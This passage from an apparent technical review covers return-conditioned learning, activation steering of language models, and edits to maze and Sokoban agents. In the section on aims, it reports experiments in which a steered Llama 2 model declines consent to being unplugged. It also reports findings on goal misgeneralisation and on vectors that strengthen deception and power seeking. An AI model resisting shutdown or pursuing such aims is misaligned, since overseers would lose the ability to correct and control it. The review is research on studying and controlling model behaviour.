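More data does not help. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) used a version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, and found that training on all 5 million recorded steps worked no better than training on 5% of them. They also proved that, even with unlimited data, a model can consistently achieve a requested outcome only if knowing that outcome reveals nothing about how the environment's chance events will turn out. A return of 10 fails this condition because it reveals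 that the gamble wins.

Requesting 5 would solve the problem in the table, but the user has to know to request 5, and sometimes no number works. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a case where every attempt returns either 1 (success) or 0 (failure). Suppose the good action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the data, while the bad action succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. Successes with the good action are then 9% of all attempts, and so are successes with the bad one. A model asked for success therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts, when it could succeed in 90% by always picking the good action.

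That is still much better than the 18% in the data. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves more generally that if the label records true success or failure, a model that exactly imitates the successful attempts never does worse than the policy that produced them. The relative improvement is at least the square of the coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of the actions' success rates. The model therefore hardly changes if the available actions succeed about equally often. With two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, conditioning on success raises the overall rate only from 50% to 50.005%.

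The harm comes from labels that misrepresent the objective, such as "returned at least 10". Russo proposes assigning success labels randomly, based on returns. In the gambling task, each attempt would count as a success with probability equal to its return divided by 10. About 250 safe attempts and 50 gambles would then count as successes, so a model asked for success chooses the safe option five times in six and earns 4.33 on average, up from 3 in the data. Collecting new attempts with that model and repeating the procedure raises the average to about 4.85. This method makes slower progress in cases where a threshold would have been harmless. In Russo's example with 100 options, one clearly better than the rest, a moderately high threshold finds the best option faster, while a very high one favours volatile options with poor averages.

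Paster and colleagues change the code instead. Their method, ESPER, groups attempts by the agent's behaviour and not by its luck, then labels each attempt with the average return of its group. In the example, every safe attempt would be labelled 5 and every gamble 1, whether it won or lost. On their 2048 task, where the score is the share of games won, the best result rose from 0.57 with ordinary returns to 0.81 with ESPER. But ESPER has to learn how the environment responds to actions, and Paster and colleagues expect that it may fail where those responses are too hard to predict.

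### Outcomes that are rare or missing in the data

Luck is not the only obstacle. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound how far the average return $J$ can fall short of the requested return $f$, for rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

$$f - J \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that an action doesn't have its usual result, $\alpha$ is the share of attempts that achieved the requested return, and $H$ is the number of steps. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the model achieves the requested return, provided the data is unlimited and contains examples of that return. With limited data, a small $\alpha$ is a problem even when $\epsilon$ is zero. The paper constructs a task without randomness in which learning the better first move takes on the order of $10^{H/2}$ attempts, or ten billion for a task of 20 steps.

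Methods that learn the value of each step can join the beginning of one attempt to the end of another, but conditioning on returns cannot do so in general, which matters for the test of new routes. Suppose that in some records an agent planning a wedding loses its hall, contacts a marquee company and gives up, and that in others the agent starts with a marquee company and the wedding takes place. Together the records contain a full route from a lost hall to a wedding, but no single record does, so a code for success may not produce that route.

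In experiments by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, value-based methods did better on most datasets, and by the widest margin in mazes where the agent had to combine parts of different attempts. The Decision Transformer did best on a pen-manipulation task with data from 25 fairly good human demonstrations.

If someone requests a return of 20 in the gambling task, no attempt matches, and the formula divides zero by zero. The network still outputs an action, but nothing in its training determines which. In practice the results are mixed. Chen and colleagues found that on Seaquest, another video game, the Decision Transformer could sometimes extrapolate to requests above the highest return in its data. *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that a policy for a four-legged robot earned more reward with a target outside the training range than with no target.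 *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the best request for a simulated walking robot varied by dataset. It was 0.8 times the highest recorded return for one dataset and exactly the highest for two others.

One can cap requests at the highest return in the data, but that also rules out useful extrapolation. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* instead adds a training term that keeps the model close to recorded behaviour. With requests at expert level, this matched or exceeded the unmodified method's best result on all three datasets. A reasonable request can also become impossible partway through a task. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (2023) gives the example of a Pong player one point from losing who still has a target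 of 20.

### Success labels for language models

Language models already learn from outcomes in a similar way. Developers sample many answers, keep those that are correct or that people rate highly, and fine-tune the model on them. Russo treats this as the same operation as conditioning on success. This fine-tuning gives the model one fixed behaviour, whereas a code would let a user switch between outcomes. When the model only writes an answer, each token it chooses is always added to the text, so outside luck plays no part and the training objective matches what the model will face in use.

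The results of an agent that writes to halls and waits for replies depend partly on luck. Suppose the agent could also wait for the cancelled venue to reopen, and that this occasionally saved a wedding in the training data. With the code "the wedding took place", waiting becomes more likely only if it worked more often than the agent's choices did on average. But if the code is "the wedding took place at no extra cost", waiting may be the only action that ever led to that outcome, in which case the agent would wait every time.

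## Adding vectors to a model's activations

Activation addition (ActAdd) needs only a trained model and two short prompts. Turner and colleagues found most of their example prompt pairs within minutes. By contrast, a developer has to build control codes into a model during training, and PPLM has to compute gradients for every token.

### From two prompts to a steering vector

Suppose someone wants GPT-2-XL to continue the text "I hate you because" in a loving way. The procedure is as follows:

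1. **Contrast pair.** Choose a prompt that has the property, $p_+$ = "Love", and one that has the opposite, $p_-$ = "Hate". Pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. **Layer.** Choose a layer $l$, here layer 6 of 48. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before that layer, $h_+^l$ and $h_-^l$.
3. **Difference.** Subtract the recordings position by position to get the steering vector, $h_+^l - h_-^l$.
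4. **Steering strength.** Multiply the vector by a number $c$, here 5.
5. **Position.** Run the model on the user's text up to layer $l$, add the multiplied vector from token position $a$ onwards, and let the remaining layers run as usual:

$$h^l \leftarrow h^l + c\,(h_+^l - h_-^l)$$

Adding the vector changed GPT-2-XL's continuation from "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

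The subtraction removes what the two prompts have in common. If the residual stream had only two entries, and "Love" produced (4, 7) and "Hate" produced (1, 7), the difference would be (3, 0). The second entry, which might represent that the text is a single capitalised word, cancels out.

Turner and colleagues add the vector at the start of the user's text, so a vector from one-word prompts changes the activations for only the first word or two. This still affects the continuation because attention carries information from those positions to later ones. When they first described the method, they also tried adding a wedding vector at the end of the text, which produced slightly more wedding words but often broke the grammar where the continuation began.

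Adding a "weddings" vector to a model's activations works differently from adding the word "weddings" to its prompt. Turner and colleagues compared the vector with the word placed in front of each sentence. Both made wedding-related sentences easier for the model to predict, with the vector lowering perplexity by 12.5% and the word by 11%. On unrelated sentences, the vector left perplexity almost unchanged, while the word raised it by 13%. This doesn't show that vectors beat good prompts, because a single stray word is a poor prompt.

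### Averaging over many pairs

"Love" and "Hate" differ in spelling and in the phrases they appear in, as well as in sentiment, and a vector computed from this pair alone includes all of those differences. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs, a method known as CAA.

Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question with two different answers. For example, a question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and asks whether it consents. One prompt ends with the letter for "yes" and the other with the letter for "no". If $a_L(p, c)$ is the activation at layer $L$ on the answer letter $c$ after question $p$, the steering vector is

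$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-) \in D} \big[a_L(p, c_+) - a_L(p, c_-)\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of questions, $c_+$ the letter that matches the behaviour and $c_-$ the other letter. The question is the same within each pair, so its content cancels. If the matching answer is A about as often as B, the difference between the letters averages out as well.

When Panickssery and colleagues chose an answer letter for the model and let it continue writing, the model typically went on to justify that answer. The activations on the letter therefore seem to contain some preparation for the argument that follows.

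CAA adds its vector at every token position after the user's prompt, including each token the model generates, whereas ActAdd changes only a few positions at the start.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Both methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write this as

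$$h = \sum_i \beta_i\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, and $\beta_i$ measures how strongly the concept is present. The directions are nearly perpendicular, so adding $m$ times $d_i$ raises $\beta_i$ by $m$ and leaves the other concepts almost unchanged. Turner and colleagues add that the direction for a property must stay roughly the same across many inputs. Otherwise there would be no reason to expect a vector computed from "Love" and "Hate" to work on a text about someone's friend.

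Successful steering is evidence for the hypothesis because it shows that the model uses the direction, not just that the information is present. The vector's size alone doesn't explain the effect, since the text hardly changed when the researchers added a random vector as large as the difference between "Anger" and "Calm". However, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) cites findings that small models encode some information nonlinearly and that some features occupy several dimensions. The hypothesis probably holds for some properties and fails for others.

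### From strength to probability

The hypothesis leads to a prediction about how much a vector changes behaviour. Suppose that a simple classifier can read the concept from the activations, so that the probability $p$ of the behaviour depends on a weighted sum of their entries. Adding $m$ times the concept's direction then raises that sum by a fixed amount for each unit of $m$:

$$\log \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log \frac{p}{1-p} + a\,m$$

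The left side is the log-odds after steering, $m$ is the steering strength, and $a$ is a constant that depends on the vector. If a model shows some behaviour 10% of the time, the odds are 1 to 9 and the log-odds are about −2.2. A shift of 3 brings the log-odds to 0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 69%. The effect on the probability depends heavily on the starting point:

| Probability before steering | After a shift of 3 | After a shift of 6 |
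|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 28.8% |
| 10% | 69.1% | 97.8% |
| 50% | 95.3% | 99.8% |

A moderate push can thus make an occasional behaviour dominant, while a behaviour that the model almost never shows remains rare.

Bigelow and colleagues connect this to learning from examples in a prompt. They treat the vector as changing how likely a concept is before the model reads anything, and the examples as evidence for it. With $N$ examples, the log-odds are

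$$a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ describes the model's starting tendency, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how quickly examples accumulate as evidence. With invented values $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the unsteered model needs 36 examples to reach a probability of 50%. A vector that contributes a shift of 3 reduces this to 9.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of statements associated with personas such as a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make each statement. "Yes" matched the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that only made the model answer "yes" more often would not make its answers match the persona more often. They fitted the formula's four constants to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the results at others.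 The predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98.

This strongly supports the log-odds account, within limits. The formula describes averages over many statements, but individual inputs vary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how many inputs a vector moves in the wrong direction. The relationship also did not hold at large strengths, and steering had no clear effect in another model, phi-4-mini.

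On this account, adding the vector makes the model more likely to answer as a certain character would, which doesn't require a new goal. The result is therefore as consistent with a change of persona as with a change of goal.

### Why more strength is not always better

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied what happens to individual words as the strength $\alpha$ increases. They used a simplified network in which the steered vector leads directly to the output, with no layers in between. Steering then changes the probability of each token $z$ according to

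$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

The vector is computed from two groups of texts, one with the concept and one without. $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of $z$ after texts in the first group, minus its average after texts in the second. This has the same form as DExperts, except that the model's own predictions on the two groups replace those of the expert and anti-expert.

Consider again the text "The soup was", with invented values of $M$: −1 for "cold", 1 for "hot" and 2 for "delicious".

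| Strength | cold | hot | delicious | hot or delicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 22.6% | 36.9% | 40.5% | 77.4% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 32.9% | 59.7% | 92.6% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 16.8% | 82.7% | 99.5% |

The combined probability of the two favourable words rises steadily, but the probability of "hot" rises and then falls as "delicious" replaces it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens in their model follow this rise and fall. Only tokens with the highest $M$ keep rising, so very few words remain likely at high strength. They report that experiments on eleven language models agree with the theory.

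This theory defines a concept as a set of tokens, which suits topics and sentiment. A goal has no obvious set of tokens. For example, the most useful message from the agent trying to save a wedding was "Are you free on the 14th?", which doesn't mention a wedding. A real transformer has more layers after the edit, so a vector could change more than word choice, but the theory does not show whether it does.

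### Results on topic, sentiment and toxicity

The rise in wedding talk from about 2% to over 90% comes from a single opening, "I went up to my friend and said". In a broader test, Turner and colleagues generated 100 continuations for each of several one-word topics and had GPT-3.5 judge their relevance. Relevance rose by 5 to 20% for most topics but did not rise for "art". The wedding result is therefore closer to a best case than a typical one.

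In the sentiment test, models had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment, steered with the vector from "Love" and "Hate". The toxicity test used 1,000 openings from a standard collection. The table gives the average toxicity score and the share of reviews whose continuation had the desired sentiment. PREADD is a decoding method that contrasts the model's predictions with and without an added prompt.

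| Model and method | Toxicity | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 17.5% | 44.5% |
| OPT, prompt | 0.200 | 30.7% | 36.5% |
| OPT, ActAdd | 0.112 | 43.2% | 56.4% |
| OPT, PREADD-S | 0.134 | 63.1% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3, unsteered | 0.114 | 13.8% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3, ActAdd | 0.108 | 26.8% | 66.9% |

ActAdd improved on the unsteered model in every column, although it reduced toxicity only slightly for Llama-3. PREADD-S changed the sentiment of OPT's reviews more often than ActAdd did, in both directions, but its text was much less fluent. ActAdd's results were competitive for a method without training, but they all concern attributes of the text, such as sentiment and toxicity, rather than the model's goals.

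### Vectors that failed

Some of the vectors Turner and colleagues tried had no useful effect. The model still wrote insults when they added "Love" without subtracting "Hate", and it wrote broken sentences when they added a wedding vector at strength 100. They also spent about an hour looking for a pair that would make GPT-2-XL write in French, but did not find one.

The failure most relevant to goals was a vector meant to make GPT-2-XL follow a rule. The positive prompt stated that the speaker follows the word "goose" with a special scream, and the negative prompt was "I can say goose". Given a text about geese in New York's parks, the steered model produced confused exclamations instead of following the rule. Like this rule, a goal requires different actions in different circumstances, so a method that can add excitement but not a simple condition might have trouble with goals. However,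 one failed vector in a 2019 model is weak evidence, because GPT-2-XL might not have followed such a rule from a prompt either.

Even an example listed among the successes, which used the pair "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" and "I talk about people getting hurt", shows how literally a vector can work. The user's text described a rock flying towards a child who could not get away. Without steering, the model wrote that the rock hit him in the head, and with steering it wrote that the rock "was never talked about". The vector prevented a description of the injury, but largely by inserting the wording of its own prompt. Another pair, which placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and in France, led the model to send visitors to the Vatican, which looks more like a changed belief about the world than a changed aim.

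Turner and colleagues did not test reasoning, and they doubt that activation engineering can teach a model a new skill.

### Questions about aims

Panickssery and colleagues came closer to studying goals with CAA, because they steered several behaviours named after aims. These include corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct or change the system, and myopic reward, a preference for a small benefit now over a larger one later. A third, "survival instinct", has a confusing label, since a higher score in their results means the model accepts being switched off.

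They tested each vector on 50 new multiple-choice questions and on open questions, where GPT-4 rated the written answers from 0 to 10. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat at steering strengths of −1, 0 and +1:

| Behaviour | Probability of the matching choice | Rating of written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts correction | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Accepts shutdown | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
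| Prefers immediate reward | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |

Most of the changes were in the intended direction, and several were large. The vectors also added to the effect of instructions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an instruction to be corrigible raised the probability of the corrigible choice from 0.57 to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93.

The model was told that its operators had to unplug it. With the shutdown vector added (at strength 2), it wrote that it would not resist. With the vector subtracted, it wrote that it did not consent because unplugging would hinder its ability to learn. The second answer makes the model appear to have a goal and to argue from it.

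The two formats do not always agree, though. In the last row of the table, adding the vector for immediate reward slightly lowered the probability of the impatient choice but made the written answers much more impatient. The gap was wider in a model that the researchers had first fine-tuned to choose the patient answer. With the vector added, that model's probability of an impatient choice was 0.01, while its written answers received an average rating of 6.0. If one preference determined both kinds of answer, they should have moved together.

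Even if they agreed, the questions would only measure what the model says about an aim. One question offers a cupcake now or a double portion in half an hour, but the model receives nothing whichever it chooses. A steered model that chooses the cupcake now might have become impatient, or might be writing as an impatient character. The corrigibility vector could also work by making the model more likely to say that it consents.

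To separate these possibilities, an experimenter could give the model a task with several rounds, in which taking a small payment early forfeits a larger one later. If the model now aims for quick rewards, it should take the early payment, and look for another way to get it if the usual one is blocked. If it talks impatiently but still waits, that would suggest that only its manner has changed. Panickssery and colleagues showed that the effect generalises modestly, from multiple-choice answers to written arguments, but their experiments included no task in which the model had to act on its answer.

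### Which properties steer well

Steering works much better for some properties than for others, and several researchers have looked for the reason. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each one they computed a vector from 200 examples, half of them showing the behaviour and half showing its opposite or a neutral alternative. GPT-4.1 scored the steered answers from 0 to 100, along with answers from the same model when a prompt described the role instead:

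| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The fifth category, style and format, gave mixed results. Double spacing steered well, but capital letters often did worse than with a prompt.

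Bas and Novak conclude that vectors can strengthen a disposition that the model already has but can't supply knowledge. To answer as Marie Curie, a model needs facts about her life, and adding a vector doesn't retrieve them. The 2023 conjecture rests on similar reasoning, that an edit can only select among goals that the weights already encode. However, when Bas and Novak varied the strength of their vectors, personas and formatting reached the highest peak scores, above personality traits and misalignment. This complicates the division, because the ranking of categories seems to depend on how one chooses the strength. As strength increased, scores in most cases rose and then fell, while answers became steadily less coherent.

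In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) examined 36 writing-style preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They tuned the layer and strength separately for each preference. Six preferences were among the ten most steerable in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Rhyme, screenplays, tweets, question-and-answer format, third-person narration and conditional expressions were among the ten least steerable in both.

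Their explanation is that vectors work best for common styles that affect a whole text. A formal tone applies to nearly every sentence, while a rhyme matters mainly at the end of a line. The method adds the same vector at every position, so it can't easily concentrate its effect there. This doesn't explain why steering toward emojis worked well only in Qwen, and toward onomatopoeia only in Llama, which suggests that a model's own tendencies matter too.

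Vectors also interfered with each other. When Subbiah and colleagues applied two at once, the average score for the two styles fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and how the vectors were combined. With four vectors, most methods produced little or none of the desired styles. An agent usually has to balance several aims, such as saving a wedding and staying within a budget, so such interference would be a serious obstacle if vectors for goals behaved the same way.

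Across their 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found that how much activations differed between examples with and without a property did not predict how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045). Using more examples did help, and for a vegan persona, a larger set made higher steering strengths usable.

Billa found a better predictor of how well steering works for simple facts. He applied the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer and checked how often the correct next word already ranked first. Across 24 groups of concepts in five models, a concept's highest score at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering it. The continent of a place scored about 0.7 and was easy to steer, while whether a number is odd or even scored below 0.05 and could hardly be steered.

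Adding a vector changes the next word only if the model's output step translates the vector's direction into that word. Activations can contain information that the output step doesn't translate. On geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, a small trained network could recover the right answer from the activations every time, while the model's own output step got at most 28% right. So even if a probe can read an agent's goal from its activations, adding a vector may not steer that goal. Billa's measure can't directly show whether a goal can be steered this way, because it requires a concept whose answer is a single word.

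Most of these findings suggest that goals may be hard to steer with vectors. A goal, like a rhyme, requires different things at different moments, and often no particular word marks the useful next step. The main exception comes from Bas and Novak, who list power seeking among the behaviours that vectors strengthened most compared with prompts. A judge scored the model's answers to questions, so the result shows that the vector changed how the model writes about power, but not whether an agent with the same vector would try to gain it.

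## Redirecting a network trained to solve mazes

An experimenter can see an agent's choices in a maze from where it walks, and can list in advance the places it might be heading for. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) edited such an agent's activations at every step of its walk. The 2023 conjecture came from this study.

### Cheese or corner

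The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch. At each step it receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to moving in each of four directions and to staying still. It has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current picture. Langosco and colleagues trained it with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which they always placed within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze.

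In training, going to the cheese and going to the corner required nearly the same moves, so the reward barely favoured one over the other. Mini and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. The agent sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes ignored it and went to the corner, and in some mazes reached neither. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which is when a network outside its training conditions competently pursues a target that its developers didn't intend.

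Whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner is partly predictable. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 runs in mazes with a decision square, the junction where the path to the cheese leaves the path to the corner. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three features: the number of steps from the junction to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two squares, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The agent went for the cheese less often when these distances were larger.

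The second feature is surprising, because an agent that only minimized path length would ignore straight-line distance. But the evidence for its influence is weak, since the model is still right 81.7% of the time without it. Leaving out the distance from the cheese to the corner lowers accuracy to 75.9%.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze determines which one it pursues. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes the same network more mechanically. Some of its components add support for the move towards the cheese in one maze and for the move towards the corner in another, and the agent makes the move with the most total support. If so, an edit can redirect the agent by changing which move has the most support, without creating a new goal.

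### Channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, there are 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid whose positions correspond roughly to places in the picture. Mini and colleagues inspected these grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose high values moved with the cheese.

If these channels carry only the location of the cheese, their values should be interchangeable between mazes that have cheese in the same place. In a resampling test, the researchers ran the network on a second maze, copied the values of the 11 channels into a run on the first maze, and let the later layers continue as usual. Across 200 mazes, the most likely action at the junction changed in 40% of cases when the second maze had its cheese somewhere else. It changed in 11% when the cheese was in the same place, a figure that would have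 been close to zero if the channels carried only location.

They also measured the average change in action probabilities over all the squares of 30 mazes, with 11 randomly chosen other channels for comparison:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese in the second maze mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But replacing these channels had a larger effect than replacing the others even when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. They may also carry some information about the walls, or they may simply have more influence on the agent's moves.

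### Setting a target by hand

In the simplest intervention, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55, one of these channels, to +5.5. Real cheese produces a value of about 0.6 there. The agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation.

To measure this, they removed the cheese, chose a target square, and computed the probability that the agent would take the shortest path to it. Longer paths are less likely in any case, so they took the geometric mean over the $t$ steps:

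$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

Here $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the correct move at step $i$. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, gave 0.695. If every step on a ten-step path had these probabilities, the agent would have a 1.3% chance of walking it without a detour under the first edit and a 2.6% chance under the second. An agent can take a detour and still reach the target, so the measure understates how often it gets there, but neither edit gives full control.

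The agent starts at the bottom left, and squares far from its usual route to the top right were the hardest to steer it to. The edit made the agent more likely to reach the target at every distance, but when the target was far from the route, the agent often still headed for the top right corner. Resampling had the same limit. When the copied activations came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the agent still mostly went to the top right.

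Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. The network therefore probably also tracks cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

### Vectors for the cheese and the corner

Mini and colleagues also computed steering vectors from pairs of mazes, much as ActAdd does from pairs of prompts. The "cheese" vector is the difference between the activations $h$ for a maze with its cheese and for the same maze without it, with the agent on its starting square:

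$$v_{\text{cheese}} = h(\text{cheese}) - h(\text{no cheese})$$

On the starting square, subtracting this vector leaves exactly the activations the network would have in the same maze without cheese. The network's input changes once the agent moves, but subtracting the same vector still lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the junction from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. Adding a random vector of similar size made the agent's moves incoherent.

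The researchers computed the "top-right" vector by subtracting the network's activations for the original maze from those for a copy with an extra path to the extreme top right of the grid. They had noticed that such a path makes the agent more likely to head that way.

| Edit | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Turns towards the cheese much less often |
| Add the cheese vector | No more likely to turn towards the cheese |
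| Add the top-right vector | More likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No less likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the cheese vector and add the top-right vector | Ignores the cheese and heads for the corner |

The result in the last row surprised the researchers, who had expected the two vectors to interfere with each other. But the two edits hardly conflict, since an agent that ignores the cheese usually heads for the corner anyway. A harder test would combine vectors that steer the agent in opposite directions.

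Turner, who supervised the study, tried the top-right vector at several strengths. In one maze, the vector had a minor effect at a strength of 0.5 and a strong effect at 1, and raising the strength to 5 added little. At 20, the agent became more likely to move down or left, away from the corner.

He also applied vectors from one maze in another. A top-right vector from one large maze worked in a second, but one from a small maze sent the agent to the middle of a larger maze. This is probably because small mazes sit in the centre of the picture, surrounded by padding, so their top-right corner is near the middle of a large maze. Mini and colleagues found that a cheese vector works in another maze only if the cheese there is within about two squares of where it was in the first maze. Both vectors therefore seem to represent places in the picture rather than "cheese" or "corner" in general.

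Turner found that subtracting the cheese vector also worked in nearly all of 14 other networks, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese in smaller or larger regions. The clear exception was a network that never went out of its way for cheese, even before the subtraction.

### A new goal or a false location

The edit to channel 55 may redirect the network without changing its goal, just as a false address can send the wedding agent to the wrong hall without changing what it is trying to arrange. The network's activations normally represent where the cheese is, and the edit makes them represent it somewhere else. An agent that still aimed for cheese would then walk to the wrong square.

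Most of the evidence on the cheese vector fits the reading that it represents "there is cheese here" rather than how strongly the cheese attracts the agent. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector often made the agent move the same way as removing the cheese from the picture did, though not in every maze. On this reading, adding the vector gives the network no new information, because the cheese is already in the picture. If the vector represented attraction, adding it should have made the attraction stronger, and it should have worked wherever the cheese was.

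The top-right vector is harder to interpret. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give to the corner and that the vector raises it. That would be closer to a change of goal, but it doesn't explain why subtracting the vector had no effect, and Turner had no explanation either. Perhaps the vector represents the extra path used to compute it. Most mazes have no such path, so subtracting the vector would barely change the agent's moves.

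One can object that the distinction is too fine for such a simple network, which may not store its goal separately from its information about the maze. Its goal of reaching cheese may be only an attraction to whatever place these channels mark, in which case moving the mark also changes the goal.

An edit that redirects the agent could be setting a location or a goal, and the two readings predict different behaviour. An edit that sets a location has to be changed whenever the target moves, while one that sets a goal specifies a kind of object, which the agent finds wherever it is. To test which is happening, an experimenter could put two objects in a maze, say cheese and a star, find an edit that makes the agent go to the star, and then swap the objects without changing the edit. If the agent follows the star, the edit selects a kind of object. If it returns to the same square, where the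 cheese now is, the edit selects a place. This test can't be run on the maze network, because it only learned to find cheese.

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, comes closest to this experiment. It studies a network with five convolutional layers trained on Heist, a maze game in which the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, always in that order, to open the locks on the way to a gem. The test mazes had no locks. The three keys and the gem were each at the end of a separate corridor, and their positions varied between trials.

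Without steering, the agent went to the blue key first in 93% of trials. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 made it choose the red key in 52% of trials, and a small offset in an earlier layer raised this to 75%. The keys changed places, so the offset was selecting a kind of object rather than a corridor. Vectors like those of Mini and colleagues were much less effective in this network.

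This still doesn't establish a change of goal. The layer's activations are strongly negative at the start of a game and rise each time the agent collects something. Adding a positive number makes them resemble a later stage, at which the agent would already have the blue key. So the agent may still have the goal of completing the sequence, with a false record of how far it has got. (This doesn't explain why a negative offset leads to the red key, and the offsets also push the activations outside their normal range.)

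Adding a lock to the maze could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the green key is behind a lock that only the blue key opens, and the experimenter applies the offset that normally sends the agent straight to the green key. If the offset makes the agent aim for the green key while still registering that it has no blue one, the agent would fetch the blue key first. If the offset instead makes the agent register the blue key as already collected, it would go to the lock and get stuck.

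Some edits to this network select an object, but another intervention selected a location. Setting the activations for a region of the maze to zero made the agent avoid that region, whichever object was there. Editing 13 of the 32 channels in a layer was enough to do this in every trial.

### Editing the plan of a Sokoban agent

An edit can also change the route without changing the goal. This has happened in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that carries activations from one step to the next and uses them to build a plan. When a wall appeared across a planned route, the network's activations soon contained a different route for the same box.

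To read the plan, Bush and colleagues trained probes that predict two things for each square: from which direction the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Each probe has a vector $w_k$ for every possible answer $k$, including "never". Adding that vector to the activations $g$ at a square $(x, y)$ writes the answer into the plan:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

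They designed levels with a short and a long route, for either the agent or a box. The unsteered agent took the short one. They wrote "never" on the squares of the short route at every step, and a direction at the beginning of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it. The table gives the share of 200 levels of each type that the agent then solved by the long route:

| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
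|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results varied widely among random vectors, but most of the gaps are large. After the edit, the probes also showed the long route in the network's plan. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level, so the boxes still ended up on their targets. This is a change in the choice of means, one of the five possibilities for the booking agent.

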